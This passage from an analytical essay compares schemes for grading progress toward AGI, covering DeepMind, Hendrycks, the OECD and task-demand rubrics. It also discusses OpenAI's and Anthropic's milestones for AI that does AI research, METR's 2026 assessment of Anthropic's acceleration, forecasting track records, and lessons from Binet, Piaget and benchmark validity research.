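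The scheme crosses five levels of performance with two degrees of generality, narrow and general. (Level 0 is for software without AI, such as a calculator.)

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
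| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

From level 2 up, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as people fluent in English for a test of English writing. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the team judged that leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which put them at level 1 overall.

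The team made these ratings itself, called them approximate and gave no measure of how far independent raters would agree. Raters could easily disagree about the image generator DALL-E 2, for example. The team rated it Expert because it produced better pictures than most people can draw, but added that it might be only Competent in practice because most users struggled to write good prompts.

Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks to include, whether any were compulsory and whether the people in the comparison could use tools. They expected the share of tasks a system must pass to be "a very high percentage", but elsewhere they wrote of "most" tasks or "the majority".

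Another criticism is that the DeepMind scheme treats generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose five levels of generality. At the fourth level, an agent can operate successfully across most human cognitive domains. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems by the number and variety of tasks mastered, while the DeepMind scheme grades minimum performance across tasks.

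A September 2025 revision of *Levels of AGI* renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the 2023 ratings. Google DeepMind's later work has focused on describing a system's strengths and weaknesses in more detail.

### Dividing general ability into domains

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a procedure for testing ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

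Evaluators would give the system private tests of each faculty, and an independent party would check the tests and the results. A large sample of people would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.

The human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, a very different group from the skilled adults used for comparison in 2023. A system that programs as well as the median programmer would be at the 50th percentile on the older scale but near the top of the newer sample, because most adults can't program. "Human-level" therefore means little unless the comparison group is specified.

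*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes this objection further. It argues that there is no standard set of tasks or human baseline, and that people are not general problem-solvers because their skills fit a narrow range of circumstances. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't define AGI. This is a serious problem for a mathematical definition but a smaller one for a stage scale, which can use such a comparison as long as the sample, tasks and tools stay fixed.

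Burnell and colleagues profiled only hypothetical systems, because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google DeepMind was launching a public competition to build the missing tests.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did score real models. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research into how people's results on different mental tests are related. Each domain is worth ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI:

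| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A model gets points for being able to do specified tasks, such as remembering a story or following a rule the user set in an earlier conversation. The definition has no fixed dataset or automatic scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues say anyone can assess the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two assessors could choose different questions and reach different totals.

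GPT-5's score of 57% measures abilities that educated people commonly have, not the share of jobs it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition does not directly predict automation.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, focuses more on work. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in beta in 2025, have nine scales. Seven cover language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, learning and memory, and critical thinking, including about one's own thinking. The other two cover physical abilities, one for handling objects and one for robots. The DeepMind scheme does not require physical abilities and Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out, so a system without a body could score 100% on the latter's definition and still be at the bottom of two OECD scales.

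Each OECD scale has five levels. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators* describes level 1 as very basic functions and level 5 as full human capacity. AI systems reach a level only if they show the abilities it describes "accurately and consistently", a stricter standard than the 50% success rate used for METR's headline time horizons. In the 2025 ratings, AI was at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

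The OECD relied heavily on expert judgement, partly because it found that adequate benchmarks for the advanced levels often didn't exist. Over five years, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. Review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how often experts agree, as having several of them rate a system separately would. The *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) also includes a tenth scale, for consciousness. The main set of nine leaves it out, which makes sense because those scales measure what systems can do.

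These schemes divide the mind differently. Hendrycks and colleagues devote three of their ten domains to memory, while Burnell and colleagues devote one of ten. The OECD combines memory with knowledge and learning in one of its nine domains. If the domain scores were simply averaged, a model that can't retain new information would therefore lose more under one scheme than under another.

### Rating the demands of each task

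Another approach rates tasks before it rates systems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for the demands a task can make, such as reasoning, subject knowledge or awareness of one's own limits. The team used a language model to assign each question a level on every rubric, and applied the method to 63 tasks and 15 language models.

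Researchers measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting how its success rate falls as questions become more demanding on that scale. The demand level at which the success rate drops to 50% can serve as the ability score. A separate program called an assessor is trained to predict whether a particular model will answer a question correctly, given the question's full set of demands.

Suppose a model has ability levels of 4 in reasoning and 2 in medical knowledge. It will probably fail a question that needs level 3 reasoning and level 4 medical knowledge, even though it reasons well enough, but it will probably solve a logic puzzle that needs the same level of reasoning and no medical knowledge. This difference could not be predicted from the model's overall benchmark average.

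The method also avoids a weakness of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. A rubric gives a new task's demand levels before any model has tried it, so one system's rating need not change when someone tests another.

The ratings still have to be reliable. Zhou and colleagues used an AI rater because people could not label so many questions by hand, and they studied agreement between raters as a check. Even a one-level disagreement can change a prediction substantially. Suppose a model has an ability of 3.5 on a scale, and the odds of success fall by a factor of 2.7 for each extra level of demand. The model's predicted chance of success on a question is 62% if a rater puts the question at level 3, but 38% if another rater puts it at level 4.

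The assessors predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used only the question's text, and their advantage was greatest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. This is direct evidence that the scales carry useful information, and the other schemes mostly lack such evidence. However, the results cover language models from early 2025 or before, and predicting success on test questions does not show that the assessors can predict performance in a job.

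### Two systems with the same average

Anyone who wants a single stage must decide how to combine the domains. Suppose two systems each have a rating from 1 to 5 in five domains. One has 3 in all of them. The other has 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. Both average 3, but whether they receive the same stage depends on the rule:

| Rule for setting the stage | Even system (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | Uneven system (5, 5, 3, 1, 1) |
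|---|---|---|
| Average of all domains | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum: the lowest domain | 3 | 1 |
| Majority: the highest level reached in at least three domains | 3 | 3 |
| Four-fifths: the highest level reached in at least four domains | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows show why the loose wording of *Levels of AGI* matters. The uneven system is at level 3 if "most tasks" means more than half, but at level 1 if it means a very high percentage. Google DeepMind's later work leans towards the stricter reading. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that the floor of a system's general capability determines its level. "Jaggedness" is their word for an uneven profile.

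*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues use an average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A model with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store long-term memories would score 90%. Only a score of 100% avoids this problem, because it requires full marks in every domain.

Averages also treat the steps between levels as equal, although the level numbers only give an order. If the top level were called 10 instead of 5, the uneven system would average 5 and the even one would still average 3. The minimum and majority rules would give the same results because they use only the order.

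The minimum rule suits uses where any serious weakness could cause a failure. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a strict version that scores each family of abilities by the system's worst result across several sets of tests. A system reaches a level only if it passes that level's threshold in every family. The thresholds can differ between families, so a scale for office work could set a much higher threshold for reasoning than for hearing.

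The minimum rule can hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so both would get 0% under this rule, even though GPT-5 scored higher in seven of the ten domains. A majority rule, which takes the highest score that a model reaches in at least six domains, would give GPT-4 20% and GPT-5 40%.

The minimum rule is also very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system is good enough in all ten domains and has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, it will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Adding more domains makes a false failure more likely.

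Strict rules can also set a higher standard than their names suggest. A system above the human median in every domain would be more consistently capable than a typical person. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to correlate, so the real share is larger, but still well below half.

The majority rule is less sensitive to a single bad result, but it doesn't account for how bad the minority of results are. It also depends on how the scheme divides abilities into domains. Suppose the scheme split one of the uneven system's weak domains in two, so that the system's ratings became 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Only half of its domains would then reach level 2, so a rule that requires more than half would move the system from level 3 to level 1. Its average would fall to 2.7, and its minimum would stay at 1.

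### A profile or one label?

A single label is easier to use in a law or contract. If a regulator requires an outside evaluation at level 3, a company needs to know whether its system is at that level, which a chart with ten bars does not show. Labels also help people who don't read technical evaluations follow the general direction of progress.

Tracking the floor may also help with safety. Morris and colleagues (2026) argue that complex harmful acts, such as planning an attack with a biological weapon, usually require several abilities at once. A rising floor may therefore be a warning sign that a system is becoming able to carry out a whole plan, even when no single score stands out.

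However, the floor can hide a dangerous strength. If one of the uneven system's two 5s is for finding software vulnerabilities, that system may need tighter controls than the even one, although no rule in the table ranks it higher. Companies that set risk thresholds deal with this by testing dangerous abilities separately.

One compromise is to publish a second number, such as Morris and colleagues' "jaggedness index". They calculate it by expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, capping extreme values, and taking the standard deviation of the results. A system that is equally far above or below people at everything gets an index of zero.

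Two tests illustrate the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above an expert average in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was better on both tests, at 2.29 and 0.47 above the same averages, and more even, with an index of 0.91. But two tests are far too few to describe a model, and using experts for only one of the baselines affects the gap. The index also doesn't show which abilities are strong. A system that is brilliant at chemistry and poor at ethics could have the same average and index as one with the opposite profile.

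A profile is better than an overall rating for deciding where to use a system. For a job that needs level 2 in social interaction and level 4 in language, an overall rating of 3 would not help. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes how the OECD now compares AI's levels with those that occupations require in the same nine domains. A smaller gap means the occupation is more exposed to AI. The OECD adds that exposure is not a forecast of job losses, which also depend on cost, regulation and other factors.

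It is most useful to publish the profile and derive labels from it, with a stated rule for each purpose. An employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised could base the label on the weakest of the abilities the job needs, while a security agency could look at the system's strongest abilities. These labels would still need arbitrary cut-offs, because ability varies gradually. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) describes even the range from AGI to superintelligence as a continuum.

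Labels are much less informative without a stated rule for applying them. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

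The evidence that the AGI Society collected for Astra is strong but uneven. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test's organisers warn that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

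Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed a more explicit rule, under which success at eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. People can check whether a system has passed, even if they dispute the choice of tasks or the number eight.

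## OpenAI's dated goal and Anthropic's capability threshold for AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set a milestone for AI that does AI research. OpenAI set dates for its milestone but did not specify a test for whether it had been met. Anthropic described a condition to be met, with no target date. Between September and November 2026, both companies announced that they had reached a milestone, but neither published enough evidence for outsiders to confirm it.

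### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Pachocki presented OpenAI's roadmap. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to have a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, which would significantly speed up human research. By March 2028, it planned to have a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that people used the term AGI in too many ways. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred to aim for a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means".

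OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Pachocki called it the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements" in *Research acceleration* (2026). It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

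The company did not refer to any test it had chosen beforehand. Its definition is also easier to meet than the 2025 description. A system can complete a three-day task and still speed up research very little, for example if researchers need two days to check the result.

OpenAI supported the announcement with data on how its researchers use AI agents:

| Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|
| By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000 | Spending on inference compute |
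| Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work | Running time |
| Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August | Research activity, though available compute had also grown |
| Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks | Performance |
| More than half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention | Dependence on people |

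The spending and running time are inputs, and a less efficient agent would increase both. Only the success rates are directly relevant to the definition. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figures also end in July, before Astra's release. The intervention figure covers tasks of up to a working day, not several days.

Stronger support comes from METR's tests, in which Astra completed about half of the tasks that take a person a working week. Most of those tasks are much tidier than research, but OpenAI's September 2026 definition also covers only well-defined tasks, so the claim is plausible under that definition. Whether Astra meets the goal as Pachocki described it in 2025 depends on how much it speeds up research, and OpenAI gave no overall figure for that. It reported that many staff believe agents are meaningfully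 accelerating research, but cautioned that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as its usage figures.

### Anthropic's evaluation intervals

Anthropic has linked its safety measures to its models' capabilities since September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test them every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The test results determined which safeguards the company needed.

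In October 2024, after reviewing the first year, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations to six months. It wanted to avoid rushed testing because its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and the extra time had helped its teams bring out the models' abilities better. It kept the fourfold increase in effective compute as another reason to carry out a full assessment.

Anthropic also dropped a safety margin. Under its first policy, evaluators were supposed to detect a dangerous capability while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed the tests in one field to do this, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

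A calendar interval allows more change between tests when progress speeds up. In an example from the current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, and 81-fold if progress is twice as fast:

| | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute per year | 9 times | 81 times |
| Time until a fourfold increase | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Growth between tests three months apart | 1.7 times | 3 times |
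| Growth between tests six months apart | 3 times | 9 times |

At the normal pace, the six-month rule would usually trigger a test before the fourfold rule, but at double pace the fourfold rule would trigger it first. Using both rules protects against a change of pace, provided the company can estimate effective compute well. The six-month rule also protects against gains that the estimate misses.

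In March 2025, Anthropic adopted separate thresholds for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. The entry-level threshold resembles OpenAI's goal of an AI research intern but sets a higher standard, because a system that needs human help on half of its tasks has not fully automated the work.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. It added that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out confidently, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The evidence in that month's risk report included a staff survey about how useful the model was. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer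 as a "no".

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies on written arguments about risk, published in regular reports, instead of a fixed set of safety levels. This lets Anthropic adopt better tests as they appear, but it gives outsiders less to check a decision against.

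### The threshold for AI research

Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases:

- **Replacement:** its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

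For the acceleration case, the new rate of progress must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress normally averaged 12 index points a year but reached 15 over the fastest three generations. A rate of 24 would double the average, but meeting the condition would require a rate of 30.

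Unlike the replacement case, which describes what a system can do, the acceleration case describes how fast a company's models are improving. A company could therefore meet the acceleration case without any one model reaching a particular level of ability.

Readers of version 3.0 had asked whether Anthropic meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, the company clarified that it meant the rate of progress, which is much harder to double. In its example, ninefold annual growth comes from a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

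Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about ten times as much effective labour from researchers. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and compute contribute equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Effective labour would then have to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

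This estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labour. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, 6.25 times as much labour is needed if labour has a weight of 50%, 3.7 times as much if the weight is 70%, and 21 times as much if it is 30%. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure of ten. METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason not to rely much on this agreement.

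### METR's assessment

In late 2026 METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had access to internal benchmark scores and data on compute, staffing and AI use, but it didn't test the unreleased models itself.

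METR's public case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz points out that including recent models visible only inside Anthropic raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: the scores may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

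METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate was 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and other factors alone would have raised the rate to about 1.18 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, when Anthropic was also making large gains from reinforcement learning.

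Both estimates warrant caution because the index consists of well-specified tasks, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

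METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

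A difference of 0.03 is far too small to be meaningful with this much uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, believes the company had crossed it by the time METR published its findings in November.

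### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic announced its own decision in documents for investors. In the first version of its stock market filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and by then it was also warning that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

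One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card is compatible with the later statement, because the card concerns a single model and the later statement the direction of the company's research.

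Waiting to observe faster research delays the response to it. Suppose research doubles in speed in January, the first models to benefit appear six months later, and analysts need three such models, released four months apart, to see the new trend. They would recognise the change after 14 months, by which time the company would have done as much research as it used to do in 28. Anthropic's planned response includes ambitious security research, much more thorough logging of its AI development and systematic alignment assessments. This work takes time, so the company needs to start before the danger is obvious.

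The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can repeat a test. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them. If Anthropic's progress slowed in 2027, outsiders could not tell whether its forecast had failed or the predicted acceleration was still to come.

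Expected acceleration is therefore a good reason to take precautions, but it is not enough to say that a system has reached a stage. If the stage required demonstrated acceleration, the public evidence would not yet confirm it. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below two, the interval includes values above and below two, and the condition also involves the fastest earlier rate, not just an average. Anthropic could keep the early warning and make it testable by publishing a date and a figure for the acceleration it expects.

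### How dated forecasts have fared

Unlike a forecaster, OpenAI can devote people and computing power to meeting its own deadline. Forecasters' dates for AI milestones have been unstable, partly because small differences in how a question is worded change the answers.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116, even though the two should arrive at about the same time because occupations consist of tasks.

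Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption by employers does not explain the 69-year gap. The dates were also 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations than in a similar survey one year before. If a government had planned for full automation around one of these dates, its plan would have depended more on the choice of question than on what the researchers knew about AI.

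In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that gives dates for much more specific events. They graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026 and found that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028.

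The team had already moved its expected date for the full automation of programming several years later in December 2025, mostly because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In spring 2026, it moved the date earlier. METR's assessment in November then suggested that AI was speeding up research a great deal.

Mowshowitz puts the acceleration METR measured several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. The comparison is rough because *AI 2027* gives speed-ups in algorithmic progress, while METR measured improvement in capabilities. Cotra says the findings, taken at face value, also point to much shorter timelines than the *AI 2027* team had projected. Other close observers also underestimated the pace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

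Despite these revisions, the *AI 2027* forecast was useful because its dates and quantities let readers see where it had been too fast or too slow. But anyone who had tied a safety measure to March 2027 would have had reason to move the measure back in February and forward again in November.

### Choosing between dates and abilities

Dates work better than capability thresholds when people have to plan. A company ordering chips or a government training evaluators needs to know roughly when to be ready, and a threshold such as "when the system can do independent research" doesn't provide a date.

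Dates also help with accountability. OpenAI set its goal for September 2026, so it had to report success or explain a failure then. Without a deadline, a company can go a long time without deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. Telling whether a date has passed also requires no test, and people rarely dispute it. Anthropic could admit that its evaluations were three days late, but nobody can say as precisely when its research reached double speed.

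Abilities are a better basis for safeguards than dates, because the danger comes from what a system can do. If a system could run a research project without supervision in 2027, waiting until March 2028 to control it would be reckless. Controls that began in 2028 would be an unnecessary burden if no system could do this by 2030. Controls based on ability would begin when a system could do the work, provided evaluators tested often enough to notice.

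Companies combine dates with capability thresholds. Under its early policies, Anthropic tested its models on a schedule and used the results to decide what to do next. This works well because a poorly chosen date makes a test too early or too late, but does not change what counts as passing.

Another option is a deadline with a test stated in advance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 for finding jailbreaks, or ways past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the company's own method had to find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, and the company would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties held between April and September. It completed the goal on 6 October,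 almost three months early, and announced this on 19 October.

Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, and deciding which findings were "more substantial in aggregate" takes some judgment. But readers knew before the work began what the system had to beat. In September 2026, OpenAI described its March 2028 goal as an automated researcher working under human supervision, whereas The Decoder had reported a fully autonomous one in 2025. OpenAI can still set a clear standard in advance by publishing the research projects the system must complete, the human help it may receive and who will judge the results.

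## What a stage scale based on demonstrated ability needs

If a company publishes its tasks, the permitted help and the judges in advance, outsiders can check whether its system passed. They still can't be sure that the tasks measure research ability, or that other judges would agree. Psychologists have worked on both problems for more than a century, since they first tried to grade children by demonstrated ability instead of age.

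### Binet's mental age

In 1904, the French education minister appointed a commission on schooling for children with learning difficulties. It ruled that schools must not move a child to a special class without an examination, but did not say what the examination should contain.

Doctors at the time relied on their impressions. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, an English edition of their papers, Binet and Simon (1916) quote an asylum doctor who received one child with four certificates, each giving a different diagnosis. They also warned that a doctor in charge of an institution might unconsciously rate children too low on arrival and too high on departure, which would make the treatment look successful. An AI company that rates its own models has a similar conflict of interest.

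Binet and Simon's 1908 scale grouped short tests by the age at which children typically pass them. A child reached the level of an age by passing all but one of the tests for that age. One seven-year-old failed every test for age seven, including copying a diamond and naming coins. He passed all but one of the tests for age five, so his level was five. Psychologists came to call this level a child's mental age.

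The scale graded children by ability but kept age as its unit. In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), Thurstone pointed out that testers were using two incompatible definitions of mental age. A mental age of eight could mean the average score of eight-year-olds, or the score for which the average age of the children who get it is eight. Suppose the children tested have an average age of 10, with a standard deviation of two years, and the correlation between age and score is 0.8. The children who get the average eight-year-old's score will then have an average age of about 8.7.

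Mental age made even less sense for adults. If average scores stop rising at 16, an average 40-year-old could be assigned a mental age of 16, 40 or anything in between. Calendar dates would be a poor unit for AI for the same reason. The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models was flat from June 2024 to February 2025, so a later model with the same loss could be placed at any month in that period.

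Thurstone wanted to replace mental age with a child's percentile among others of the same age. An AI system's percentile among current systems would fall whenever a better one appeared, so a stage scale needs either a fixed comparison group or a direct description of the tasks a system can do.

### Piaget's fixed order

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children go through four stages in a fixed order, and that within each stage they reason in a similar way about many different problems.

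Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, found that children often didn't develop abilities in the predicted order. Piaget thought that children build their concept of number partly from their understanding of classes. By six or seven, most children know that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change how many there are. But they don't reliably understand until nine or ten that a class includes its subclasses, for example that a bunch of six roses and four tulips has more flowers than roses.

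The order also varied from child to child. In one study that followed the same children over time, 13 passed a class-inclusion test before they understood that an amount stays the same when its shape changes, 12 passed it afterwards, and 13 passed both at the same time. In another study, the researcher could rank a set of classification tasks by difficulty, but only 27% of the children fitted that ranking. Later researchers found the same overall ranking, so an order can be stable on average even when most individuals don't follow it.

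Gelman and Baillargeon concluded that psychologists should describe development separately in each domain. Piaget's defenders could reply that he was wrong about particular sequences but right that abilities develop together.

Brainerd (2010), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (first published in 1978), also objects that some of Piaget's sequences were bound to appear because the later skill consists of the earlier one plus something extra. Such an order follows from the choice of tests, so it is poor evidence for a theory of how minds develop. It would be useful in a scale for AI systems, though, because a designer who wants a fixed order can build each milestone on the one before.

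### Construct validity

A model's placement in a stage called "reasoning" should depend on its ability to reason. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers justify such names. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used a keyword search, a language model and 29 experts to select the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. The experts then recorded what each paper set out to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what evidence it gave.

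| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it wanted to test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that its benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, and nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The review covers peer-reviewed work, so it may miss benchmarks that companies release themselves.

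A benchmark can be valid for a narrow ability and misleading for a broader one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. They also note that the AIME competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

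Researchers can test a benchmark's validity by comparing it with other benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for most of the analysis. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with other reasoning benchmarks.

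This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same, because stronger models tend to be better at both and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability. But a company that used these benchmarks to announce a "reasoning stage" could not show that it had measured reasoning specifically.

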